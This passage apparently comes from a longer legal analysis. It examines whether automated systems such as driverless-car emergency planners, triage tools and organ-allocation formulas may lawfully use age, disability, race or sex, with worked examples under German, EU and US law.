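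Suppose a car must swerve left toward a pedestrian aged 20, with a 10 percent chance of hitting her, or right toward a pedestrian aged 70, with an 8 percent chance. At this speed, the younger pedestrian would have a 10 percent chance of dying if hit, and the older one a 30 percent chance. These probabilities are invented, except that the older pedestrian's risk of dying if hit is three times the younger one's. A planner that ignores age has to use the same risk of death for both people if hit, say 20 percent.

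| Severity estimate | Left (aged 20) | Right (aged 70) | Car goes | Real deaths per 1,000 such emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 | 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016 | right | 24, all aged 70 |
| Adjusted for age | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 | left | 10, all aged 20 |

Using age prevents 14 deaths in every 1,000 emergencies, but ten young people die who would otherwise have lived. The shared figure of 20 percent makes no difference to the first row, because it multiplies both sides. A planner that ignores age steers toward whoever it is less likely to hit. It steers differently from a planner that uses age when the chance of hitting the older pedestrian is lower than the chance of hitting the younger one but more than a third of it, which here is between 3.3 and 10 percent.

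If the 20-year-olds had 60 years left to live and the 70-year-olds had 15, the ten deaths on the left would mean 600 lost years of life and the 24 deaths on the right would mean 360. A planner that minimised lost years would turn right again, but it would be weighting each death by age, which German and EU law forbid.

Whether they also forbid the age-adjusted estimate in the table is open to two readings.

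A lawyer for the carmaker would first argue that the planner in the second row does not weight lives, because weighting a life means making it count for more or less, and this planner counts every death as one. It uses age only to estimate how many deaths to expect, which is part of the duty to avoid and reduce harm. The carmaker can also point out that section 1e prohibits "further" weighting, which presupposes that the car has already assessed the harm. The EU text supports the carmaker even more strongly, because its drafters told manufacturers to take vulnerability into account just after they banned weighting by personal characteristics. They must have thought that a car could consider vulnerability without doing the weighting they had banned.

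The family of the 20-year-old would reply that she died because of her age. If she had also been 70, with the same lower chance of survival as the other pedestrian, the car would have gone the other way. The government's own examples of forbidden criteria include physical constitution, which covers fragility. Rule 9, which the government set out to implement, prohibits any distinction, not just unequal weights. As for the EU's sentence on vulnerability, the same regulation elsewhere gives pedestrians and cyclists as its examples of vulnerable road users, and a car can consider that a person is on foot without estimating her age.

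The arithmetic also favours the family. The software multiplies probability, severity and value weight, so tripling the severity for a 70-year-old has the same effect on the car's path as tripling the value of her life. An inspector who found an age-dependent factor of three in the software could not tell from the path alone which the developers meant. The developers would need the crash data behind the factor to show that it was an estimate of severity.

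I think the carmaker's reading better fits the ban's purpose. The ban is meant to rule out treating some lives as worth less, and protecting fragile people because they are fragile does not do that. But the family has a respectable case based on the text, and a cautious manufacturer will probably leave age out, since German law requires the authority to withdraw approval from cars that break section 1e.

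The age-adjusted planner has mixed results under the commission's test of equal advantage. At any given moment, it lowers the risk to older pedestrians and raises it for younger ones. Over a lifetime it can benefit everyone, though someone who dies at 20 never reaches the age when the adjustment would lower their risk. Someone who went through this emergency once at 20 and once at 70, each time as the pedestrian of that age, would face a total risk of about 1 percent with the adjustment and 2.4 percent without it.

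Wheelchair users are an even harder case. The EU regulation lists them, along with cyclists and people on scooters, among the road users the car must detect and respond to. A wheelchair changes how someone moves and how visible they are, so a car that ignored it would drive less safely. But a wheelchair is also strong evidence of disability, so an emergency planner that assigns wheelchair users their own injury estimate uses both a category of road user and a personal characteristic.

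The ban applies only when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, so a car can still be more careful around older people in ordinary driving. German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help, and section 1e requires driverless cars to follow the traffic rules. A car may therefore have to detect that a pedestrian is old in order to brake early but, on the stricter reading, ignore the pedestrian's age if braking fails.

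### Planners that avoid the question

Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this dispute because their planner leaves out age and relies mainly on speed and mass. It still fits the EU's instruction on vulnerability because it estimates severity separately for people outside vehicles. *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Romanova, 2024) quotes work from the same university in Munich, which says speed is attractive because engineers can relate it to severity "independently of any ethical evaluation".

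That is true of the relationship between speed and injury, but the decision to leave out age has ethical consequences. In the example above, the planner that ignores age kills 24 people, all of them old, while the other kills ten. A truck's mass is not a personal characteristic, but a planner that estimated each pedestrian's body weight would be measuring physical constitution, which would raise the same legal question as estimating age.

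*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the more recent comparison of planners, varies whose risk the car considers, so it is mainly relevant to the rule about occupants and people outside the car. When several planners comply with the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, the law gives little guidance on which to choose.

### How would anyone know?

A manufacturer that wants approval in Germany must declare that its car meets section 1e. The Federal Motor Transport Authority then decides whether to approve it. In its 2021 memorandum, the government accepted that the authority could not yet test every requirement and said that the manufacturer's declaration would be enough for the untestable ones during a transitional period. Under the decree, the authority can also demand access to a car's software and algorithms, and it must withdraw approval if the cars no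 longer comply.

EU approval also relies heavily on manufacturers' documentation. Manufacturers must analyse how the system decides on emergency manoeuvres, and the approval authority makes spot checks and runs its own tests. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives officials detailed guidance on testing but none on the paragraph that contains the ban.

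The records that a car keeps after a crash would reveal little about whether it broke the ban. The German bill lists thirteen kinds of data for the owner to store, including position, speed, weather and the software version, but not the ages the car assigned to the people around it or the injuries it predicted for them. To find out whether age affected the car's choice, investigators would have to load the same software version into a simulator and rerun the crash with only the pedestrian's age changed. On the strict reading of the ban, a change in the car's path would be enough to show a breach. The carmaker's reading is harder to enforce, because this test can't show whether the car used age to predict injuries or to decide how much each person's injuries should count.

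### Other approaches

Two years before the regulation, the EU's expert advisers proposed a less rigid approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). They doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in a dilemma. Romanova reports that they would accept that behaviour as ethical if it emerged from "a continuous statistical distribution of risk" that aimed at safer roads and at equality between categories of road users. A regulator following this approach would look at who bears the risk over millions of kilometres and worry less about any single swerve. A planner that ignored age could then fail the regulator's test if older pedestrians kept dying at a higher rate, even though it had never treated anyone differently because of their age.

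Rule changes in 2026 have not altered the EU ban. An amendment that took effect on 24 March deals with cars that park themselves, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026). It revises Annex III and adds an Annex V (European Commission, 2026), but the ban is in Annex II. In June the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185, its first general regulation on approving automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as covering cars, buses and trucks.

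The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety standard and has no rule on personal characteristics. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer overall. The government began collecting evidence for those principles in June 2025. An overall standard like this can be met even when risks are very unequal. For example, roads would be safer overall if self-driving cars halved deaths among the young and left deaths among the old unchanged.

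The United States has no federal or state equivalent of the German rule. Arizona, one of the first states to allow commercial driverless services, requires the cars to obey traffic law and to reach a safe state if the driving system fails, but has no rule on how they should choose between people. It is unclear whether civil rights statutes apply to a car's choice of path. An American developer could therefore give everyone over 70 a value weight of 0.8 without breaking any rule written for cars, but the same software could not lawfully be approved in Germany.

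## Which facts may decide who gets scarce medical care?

A driverless car in Germany may not weigh anyone's physical constitution when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another. But a German doctor with one free intensive-care bed can hardly avoid considering the patients' physical condition, because it shows which of them the bed is likely to save. The formulas that rank American patients for livers and kidneys also use sex and age, and until 2022 race was often used in the estimates that determined when a patient could start waiting for a kidney.

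### Surviving the illness, or living long afterwards

In 2020 nine disabled people complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had done nothing to protect disabled patients in case COVID-19 filled the intensive-care wards. No statute governed triage, the ranking of patients when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Doctors relied on guidelines from an association of intensive-care specialists. The guidelines based the ranking on a patient's prospects of successful treatment and listed frailty and serious existing illnesses as signs of poor prospects. The complainants feared that doctors would count their disabilities among those signs.

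Eight of the nine complainants won. The Federal Constitutional Court's order, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), allows doctors to rank patients by their chance of surviving the present illness with intensive care, because the Court held that this involves no judgment about what a life is worth. If doctors instead ranked patients by how long they would live afterwards, people whose disability shortens their lives would regularly come last, and so would people whose doctors merely assumed that it did.

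Ruth and Daniel, the crash victims in the earlier example, show how narrow the permitted prediction is. Each would survive if given the bed, so doctors cannot use that prediction to choose between them, and they may not favor Ruth because she has 12 years left to live and Daniel has 6. Daniel's lung disease would matter if it cut his chance of surviving his injuries to 40 percent while Ruth's chance was 80 percent. Doctors could then choose Ruth because of the disease, though they had to ignore it in the original example.

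The Court was wary of frailty scales, though it accepted that they can make decisions faster and more consistent. Many disabled people need help in daily life, and doctors may mistake that need for frailty even when it does not affect whether the patient will survive pneumonia. A hospital that used such a scale in a survival model would risk building the same mistake into its predictions.

The judges also cited their own ruling on hijacked planes, which forbids weighing life against life, but held that this does not stop parliament from setting criteria for who gets scarce treatment. They required parliament to act quickly but let it choose the means, such as fixed criteria, a second doctor's agreement, written records or better training.

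### A statute that lasted less than three years

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2022), allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current and short-term chance of survival. Doctors could consider other illnesses only if these considerably reduced that chance. Two experienced intensive-care specialists had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third decided. Nobody could take a bed from a patient who already had one, which favours patients who arrive first.

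The bill excluded criteria that have no effect on short-term survival, "in particular" disability, age, frailty, quality of life and longer-term life expectancy. But age does predict short-term survival in many illnesses, including COVID-19, so a doctor might have argued that the exclusion did not cover age in those cases. The more natural reading is that parliament wanted age left out altogether, and that doctors should look instead at the weak heart or failing kidneys that often come with it. This would have affected software more than it did doctors. Age would probably improve the predictions of a model trained on hospital records, but its developers would have had to remove it and rely on measurements of the patient's organs.

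Intensive-care doctors challenged the statute, and on 23 September 2025 the Court struck it down. The official notice, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c void because it is incompatible with the freedom of occupation in Article 12(1) of the Basic Law. That sounds as though doctors' freedom had outranked disabled patients' safety, but the Court's reasoning was different. Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case note for law students, reprints the main paragraphs of the order, and the argument in them has three steps:

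- Doctors' freedom of occupation includes the freedom to decide whether and how to treat a patient, so the statute interfered with it (paragraph 74).
- Only a law that parliament had the power to pass could justify the interference. The federal parliament may legislate on "measures against" communicable diseases, which the Court took to mean measures that contain or prevent disease (paragraph 94).
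- Triage rules do neither. They do not lower the risk of infection and only tell doctors how to rank patients when treatment runs short (paragraph 105).

The Court found no other federal power that covered the subject, so it belongs to the German states. The Court did not decide whether short-term survival was an acceptable criterion or whether the ban on considering age went too far. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), two of the eight judges dissented, and the ruling applies retroactively, as if section 5c had never been in force.

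The 2021 order still stands, so lawmakers must protect disabled patients. According to the Library of Congress, the Court left open the possibility of state laws modelled on section 5c or federal rules on contracts between doctors and patients. Two days after the Court published its decision, the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). Without such rules, a hospital buying triage software can consult the Court's 2021 reasoning and the profession's guidelines, but no statute lists which facts the software may use.

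### Crisis plans in the United States

American states prepare for shortages with crisis standards of care, which guide hospitals when they cannot treat everyone as usual. Two federal laws limit these standards. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

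In 2020 the US health department's Office for Civil Rights used these laws to get several states to change their plans. The first was Alabama, in April, whose 2010 plan had allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia. Pennsylvania followed later that month, Tennessee in June and Utah in August. The states dropped lists of excluded conditions and promised to assess each patient individually. Later agreements also ruled out giving patients lower priority because of their long-term life expectancy or because they would probably need a ventilator for longer than others. The office negotiated these changes without a court ruling, so they show only how the office interpreted the law.

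Even a score that measures only short-term survival can overstate a disabled patient's risk of death. Many plans used the SOFA score, which gives points for the failure of six organ systems. More points mean a worse outlook. The points for the nervous system depend on a coma scale that tests whether patients open their eyes, speak and move when asked. A fully alert patient scores 15 on the coma scale and gets no SOFA points, but an equally alert patient whose cerebral palsy prevents speech scores 11 and gets two SOFA points, although being unable to speak does not make anyone more likely to die of pneumonia. The later agreements provided for adjusting the score for such patients.

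In 2024 the department wrote much of this approach into new regulations under Section 504. Hospitals may not refuse treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, because they think the patient will be a burden on others, or because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. The regulations also prohibit hospitals from denying or limiting care by using tools that place a lower value on extending a patient's life because of a disability.

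That last provision bans giving a year of life less value because the person is disabled. A hospital could not turn a wheelchair user away because a count of quality-adjusted life years gave each of her years less than full value. The provision would not ban a score that counted her years in full, even if her disability meant she had fewer years to gain. To challenge such a score, she would have to rely on a more general provision, which restricts eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary. She has more direct protection on this point under the German Court's reasoning.

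### What hospitals must do about their tools

Under 45 CFR 92.210, part of the 2024 regulations under Section 1557, hospitals and insurers may not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI. They have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use variables that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (CustomsMobile, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

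The duty covers more than AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* says it includes triage flowcharts on paper, and Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists formulas and calculators among the covered tools. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) quotes the civil rights office's view that the duty also covers tools for prognosis and for the "allocation of resources."

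A hospital can use age or sex and still comply. The regulation requires it to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use them and to address the risk, which leaves the hospital considerable discretion. In its commentary on the rule, the office said it would look more closely at the use of race than of age, because using age more often has a sound clinical purpose.

A tool that uses a proxy is harder to catch. Swisher writes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that the department was responding to an algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it treated past spending as a measure of need. Yet, according to Swisher, the department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly. Past spending does not "measure" race in any ordinary sense, so a hospital could search its tools for the six listed attributes and miss the kind of algorithm that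 prompted the rule, although the general ban on discrimination might still apply.

These duties have outlasted several legal changes. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the Section 1557 regulations' protections for gender identity but left the duty on tools in place. The Section 1557 rules were still in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated collection of federal regulations, on 13 July 2026. On 24 July the department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, that repeal did not extend to other statutes, so it did not affect the Section 504 regulations either. Texas and sixteen other states had sued in 2024 to overturn the Section 504 regulations, but their complaint was mainly about community care and gender dysphoria, not triage.

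### Age and the best kidneys

Since December 2014 the American kidney allocation system has used a patient's age to predict survival after a transplant. Before then, waiting time mattered most. Some young patients had to rejoin the queue because they had received old kidneys that soon failed, and some old patients died with kidneys that could have worked for many more years.

The score is calculated from age, diabetes, any earlier organ transplant, and years on dialysis. A lower score means longer expected survival. The 20% of candidates with the lowest scores get priority over most other adults for the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest.

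For someone without diabetes, each year of age over 25 adds 0.047 to the raw score. A 35-year-old who has spent two years on dialysis and has never had a transplant scores 0.82, and a 65-year-old with the same history scores 2.23. If the 35-year-old also has diabetes, the score rises to 1.82, about the same as for a 56-year-old with the same history but no diabetes. Age is used here as a predictor, and another fact about the patient can outweigh an age difference of about 20 years. After the system was introduced, large age gaps between donors and recipients became less common.

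The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 lets federally funded programmes take age into account when their normal operation requires it. The health department's regulations set out four conditions, and the kidney score can plausibly meet all of them:

1. Age must stand in for some other characteristic. Here that is expected survival after the transplant.
2. The programme must need to know that characteristic. Federal rules tell the transplant network to seek the best use of donated organs, and it can't do so without some idea of how long a recipient will live.
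3. Age must be a reasonable way to estimate it. Older recipients do on average die sooner.
4. Measuring it directly for each person must be impractical.

The fourth condition is the most likely to cause trouble. The score has only four inputs, so it cannot distinguish a 65-year-old who runs marathons from one with a failing heart. If an AI could estimate each candidate's survival well from scans and blood tests, without knowing their age, it would be hard to call individual measurement impractical. Better technology would then weaken the legal case for using age, even though age predicted survival as well as before.

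The score also relies on long-term survival, which the German Court ruled out as a basis for allocating intensive-care beds. Kidneys differ from intensive-care beds in that a patient who misses one kidney can usually stay on dialysis and wait for another, and older patients remain eligible for the other four-fifths of kidneys. But the objection remains, because diabetes can be a disability and the score counts it against the patient.

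American law seems to rule out some uses of age. In 2011 the transplant network considered matching most kidneys to recipients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped the idea amid concern that it would violate the Age Discrimination Act. Eurotransplant, through which Germany and seven other countries share organs, has run a programme since 1999 that gives kidneys from donors aged 65 and over to recipients in the same age group. German hospitals take part in this programme even though German law forbids self-driving cars to value people by age.

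### Race in kidney function estimates

Kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so laboratories use the creatinine level to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same kidney function. The equation that many laboratories used from 2009 therefore multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159.

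The multiplier could delay a transplant. An American patient who is not on dialysis builds up waiting time only when estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Two 50-year-old men, one Black and one white, might both have a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre.

| Equation | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| 2021, without race | 19.7 | 19.7 |

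The Black and white patients had identical blood tests, but only the white patient could start waiting under the 2009 equation, while both could under the 2021 equation.

Removing race from the equation changed the errors in its estimates but did not eliminate them. Inker and colleagues, who published the new equation in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, compared both versions with direct measurements of kidney function. For Black participants, the typical error stayed about the same size but changed direction, from 3.7 units too high to 3.6 units too low. For everyone else, both equations typically gave estimates that were too high, and the error grew from 0.5 to 3.9 units. The direction matters for transplants because an estimate that is too high delays a sick person's entry to the queue. Estimates that are too low can do harm in other settings, for example by ruling out a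 drug or preventing someone from donating a kidney to a relative. Among equations without race, those that used both creatinine and cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle, were more accurate than those that used creatinine alone.

The transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. It then had hospitals identify Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral equation, and restored the waiting time they had lost. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 people had regained an average of about two years. This remedy also used race, since only Black candidates could benefit, but it is easier to defend than a bonus for every Black patient because each candidate needed records showing that the old formula had delayed when they qualified.

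The legal argument for removing race is strong even if the multiplier improved some estimates. American courts allow governments to classify people by race only when doing so is necessary for a compelling purpose, and here a workable alternative existed. The multiplier was also crude, because it replaced a fact about the patient's body with an average for a social category. A patient with one Black and one white parent had to be counted as either Black or white. In October 2024 the network also removed the donor's race from its index of kidney quality, which had given worse scores to kidneys from Black donors.

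### Sex in the liver score

The evidence so far suggests that a patient's own chance of surviving the present illness is the safest basis for a choice, since both the German Court and the American civil rights office accept it. Long-term survival seems open to more objections, and group membership seems the weakest substitute for knowing how ill someone is. Since July 2023, the American liver allocation system has used a formula that gives women extra points simply for being women, which on this reasoning should be open to legal challenge.

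The score, called MELD 3.0, estimates how likely a patient with liver disease is to die within 90 days without a transplant. Higher scores go first. It combines five blood tests with the patient's sex:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

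Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The score has upper and lower limits for the test results, which don't affect the following example, and it rounds the total to a whole number.

Suppose a man and a woman both have a bilirubin of 4.0, a sodium of 132, an INR of 1.8, a creatinine of 1.2 and an albumin of 2.8.

| Part of the score | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
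| Bilirubin and sodium | 8.76 | 8.76 |
| INR | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| Creatinine and albumin | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Constant | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Sex | 0 | 1.33 |
| Total | 23.19 | 24.52 |
| Rounded score | 23 | 25 |

The woman goes ahead of the man. Rounding has increased her advantage to two points, which happens about a third of the time. The rest of the time, her advantage is one point.

The extra points are again due to creatinine. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman with failing kidneys tends to have a lower creatinine level than a man whose kidneys are equally bad. The earlier score did not account for sex, so it underestimated how ill many women were. Women on the waiting list were less likely than men to get a liver and more likely to die. In the example, the 1.33 points have the same effect as raising the woman's creatinine by about 14 percent, from 1.2 to 1.37.

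Kim and colleagues, who published MELD 3.0 in *Gastroenterology* in 2021, got the number by fitting the formula to deaths among patients on the American waiting list, where women died more often than men with the same test results. The term is therefore a predictor of death and was not chosen to compensate women. In a simulation of the allocation system, 7,788 patients died on the waiting list under the new score and 7,850 under the old one, a fall of less than 1 percent. The change moved more women into a higher band of urgency but did not address every cause of the gap. For instance, many women are too small for the livers on offer.

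A man who missed out on a liver by two points could still complain that his blood tests were identical to those of the woman ahead of him and that only his sex put him behind. He would have a stronger case if he had little muscle, because his creatinine would then understate his illness as a woman's does, but he would get no extra points. A muscular woman would get the points even though she didn't need the correction.

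The network's best reply is that leaving sex out would be less accurate and would hurt women. US constitutional law also gives the network more room to consider sex than race. Courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications but only intermediate scrutiny to classifications by sex, as Swisher notes. Intermediate scrutiny requires the classification to be substantially related to an important aim. Few government aims are more important than predicting who will die within three months in order to save them.

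The sex term in MELD and the race multiplier in the kidney equation have the same statistical form, since each uses data to adjust a creatinine result by a group average. Neither their accuracy nor their use of group averages can therefore explain why only the sex term is acceptable. Part of the difference is biological, because sex has a large and well-understood effect on muscle, whereas race is a social category whose link to creatinine nobody has fully explained. The two adjustments also differ in whom they harm. The race multiplier made Black patients look healthier than they often were and kept them out of the queue for a transplant, while the sex term corrects an error that had made women lose their place in the queue.

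The defence of the sex term also depends on what doctors can measure. A cystatin C test or a scan of muscle mass could show how misleading a patient's creatinine is, whether the patient is a man or a woman. If hospitals routinely collected these measurements and they predicted death as well as the current formula does, the network would struggle to justify the 1.33 points.

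## When is using a protected attribute disparate treatment?

A man who doesn't get a liver transplant because of the sex term in MELD 3.0 can show that his sex made the difference, but that helps him only if a discrimination law applies to whoever ranked him. Each American discrimination law covers only certain actors, settings and attributes, so the same age penalty could be illegal in one system and legal in another.

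### Who has to obey

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds governments, including public hospitals, but not private companies. Three statutes apply to recipients of federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour and national origin, the Age Discrimination Act covers age, and Section 504 covers disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) also applies to state and local governments and to many private businesses that take no federal money.

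The public accommodations title of the Civil Rights Act (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *United States Code*, 2023) requires places such as hotels, restaurants and petrol stations to give people equal access regardless of race, colour, religion or national origin. It does not cover sex, age or disability.

| Law | Public hospital | Private insurer | Robotaxi choosing whom to endanger | General chatbot |
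|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | yes | no | only if a government runs it | no, but it binds an official who follows the advice |
| Title VI, Age Discrimination Act, Section 504 | yes, through federal funding | only with federal money | only with federal money, and then doubtful | only with federal money |
| ADA | yes | partly | toward passengers; probably not pedestrians | unsettled |
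| Public accommodations title | not on the list, though a public cafeteria may bring it in | no | no | probably not |

The rules for an insurer depend on what it sells. A health insurer with Medicare plans takes federal money, so Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to it. A life insurer that takes no federal money may set prices by age and, in most states, by sex. The ADA covers insurance offices, but it also lets insurers classify risks in ways that state law allows. Federal law lets health insurers selling to individuals charge the oldest adults up to three times what they charge young adults.

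For a chatbot, which law applies depends more on the user than on the software. If the official in the flooded town follows a model's advice and leaves the old people until last, the town has made that decision, and the Constitution binds the town. If a private boat owner asks the same question and gets the same answer, probably no federal discrimination law applies. Courts disagree about whether a business that exists only online is a "place" of public accommodation.

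### Two strangers and a robotaxi

Two federal laws protect a robotaxi company's passengers from discrimination. The ADA forbids companies in the business of carrying people to discriminate by disability, and section 1981, which dates from 1866, forbids anyone to refuse a contract because of race. These laws may not protect a pedestrian in the car's path, who has not asked for a ride or a contract.

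Her best argument rests on another clause of section 1981, which gives everyone the same "full and equal benefit of all laws" protecting persons and property that white citizens enjoy. Since 1991, the section has expressly covered private discrimination. A company whose software gave Black pedestrians a lower weight would arguably deny them the equal protection of traffic and injury law. But federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private party can violate this clause, because some think only a state can withhold the benefit of its laws. The section also covers only race, so it would not help a pedestrian whom the car selected because she was 75.

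The federal hate-crime statute punishes anyone who wilfully injures a person because of race or religion and, if there is a link to interstate commerce, because of sex or disability. It doesn't cover age, and it doesn't require any relationship between the parties. To convict an AI's developers, a prosecutor would have to prove that they wilfully injured someone in an emergency they had tried to prevent.

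Age is protected here only when federal money is involved. Suppose a city runs driverless shuttles with a federal grant. The Age Discrimination Act, like Title VI, forbids discrimination against any "person" under a funded programme, and a pedestrian is a person. The city would argue that these laws protect only the people a programme serves, and some courts have limited Title VI suits in that way.

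The general argument against coverage is that Congress wrote these laws to regulate jobs, homes, services and public benefits, where the victim has been refused something. At the time, no driver chose whom to hit by following a written rule. A state permit doesn't make a private operator's choice the act of the state. In *Moose Lodge v. Irvis* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a liquor licence did not do so for a private club's racial discrimination.

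No court appears to have decided when a self-driving car's use of a protected attribute is disparate treatment. Under the statutes as now written, a private robotaxi company that weighed race would face a serious claim under section 1981, but one that weighed age would probably face no federal discrimination claim. The family of a 75-year-old victim would more likely sue for negligence or defective design.

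### How strict the Constitution is

When a government chooses, the strictness of the legal test depends on the attribute. Courts apply strict scrutiny to race and intermediate scrutiny to sex, as with the kidney and liver formulas. They apply only rational-basis review to age, disability and wealth, which a rule passes if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim.

Under the Constitution, a government's use of age needs only a rational basis, which is a weak test. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that retired state police officers at 50, although Robert Murgia had passed a physical examination four months before he had to leave. A public hospital that gave everyone over 70 lower priority would therefore be more likely to violate the Age Discrimination Act than the Constitution. Disability gets the same constitutional test, but courts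 sometimes apply it more strictly. In *City of Cleburne* (1985), the Court struck down a city's demand that a home for people with intellectual disabilities obtain a special permit, because the demand appeared to rest on prejudice.

When a rule classifies people by sex, courts give statistics more weight and hold them to a higher standard. Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state's figures showed that police had arrested 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, against 0.18 percent of women that age. Young men were about 11 times as likely to be arrested, but a rule that treated them all as drunk drivers was wrong about 98 in every 100. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court found the link between sex and drunk driving too weak to justify the law and struck it down. A sex term in a public hospital's survival model would need a stronger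 link to survival than that. The sex term in the liver score is easier to defend because it only slightly adjusts a blood test and doesn't exclude anyone.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Strict or intermediate scrutiny applies automatically when a rule names a protected attribute. When a rule is neutral on its face, that scrutiny applies only if the challenger proves a discriminatory purpose.

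The leading case, *Washington v. Davis* (1976), concerned a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C. Black applicants failed it at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not violate the Constitution.

Three years later, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* concerned a state that put qualified military veterans ahead of everyone else for civil service jobs. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, so legislators knew the preference would disadvantage women. The Court still upheld it. Under the test Swisher quotes, the state must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

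Suppose two public hospitals buy the same triage score, which sends fewer Black patients to intensive care. Managers at the first hospital know this but buy it because it is cheap, while managers at the second buy it to keep Black patients out. The score harms Black patients in the same way at both hospitals, but only the second has a discriminatory purpose.

Swisher calls this doctrine "essentially useless" against algorithms because statistical optimisation has no intent. That goes a little too far, since people still choose the target variable and decide whether to keep a tool after seeing its results, and an email can show their reasons. In practice, though, tolerating a disparity is much more common than malice, and people who merely tolerate one have no reason to write such an email.

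### The price of a woman's pension

An employer or hospital whose rule refers to sex will often defend it by saying that men and women really do differ. The Supreme Court considered that defence in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978, text on FindLaw). The department paid men and women equal monthly pensions for equal service, but it required women to contribute 14.84 percent more than men because women live longer on average.

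Suppose every employee earned the same and each man paid $100 a month.

- Each woman paid $114.84, so the fund received 10,000 × $100 + 2,000 × $114.84 = $1,229,680 a month.
- A single rate that raised the same sum would be $1,229,680 ÷ 12,000 = $102.47.
- Moving to that rate would cost each man $2.47 a month and save each woman $12.37.

The department said that the $2.47 would be an unfair subsidy from men to women. The Court answered that Title VII protects individuals. A woman who dies ten years after retiring has paid 14.84 percent more than a man who lives for twenty, and she receives half as many payments. Nobody can identify her in advance, but the Court held that "even a true generalization about the class" was no reason to charge her more. One woman in the record had paid $18,171.40, including interest, where a comparable man would have paid $12,843.53. The Court didn't explain why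 this 41 percent gap was so much larger than the official 14.84 percent.

The Court's strongest argument was a comparison with race. A white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, so the department's reasoning would also have justified charging white employees more. The department was also inconsistent about sex. It required equal contributions from men and women for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer, so by its own logic it was overcharging women for those benefits.

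Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in part, noted that insurers had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843. He thought it irrational to suppose that Congress had outlawed the use of a fact everyone accepted. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, pointed out that an employer can test job applicants individually but cannot find out when an employee will die. The majority replied that in insurance, lower-risk people always subsidise higher-risk people, as healthy workers do sick ones, and that one such subsidy seems fairer than another only because people are used to it.

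Under *Manhart*, employers could still pay equal sums into each worker's account and let retirees buy whatever pension the open market offered. But in *Arizona v. Norris* (Justia, 1983), the Court later barred employers from offering only annuities that paid women less than men.

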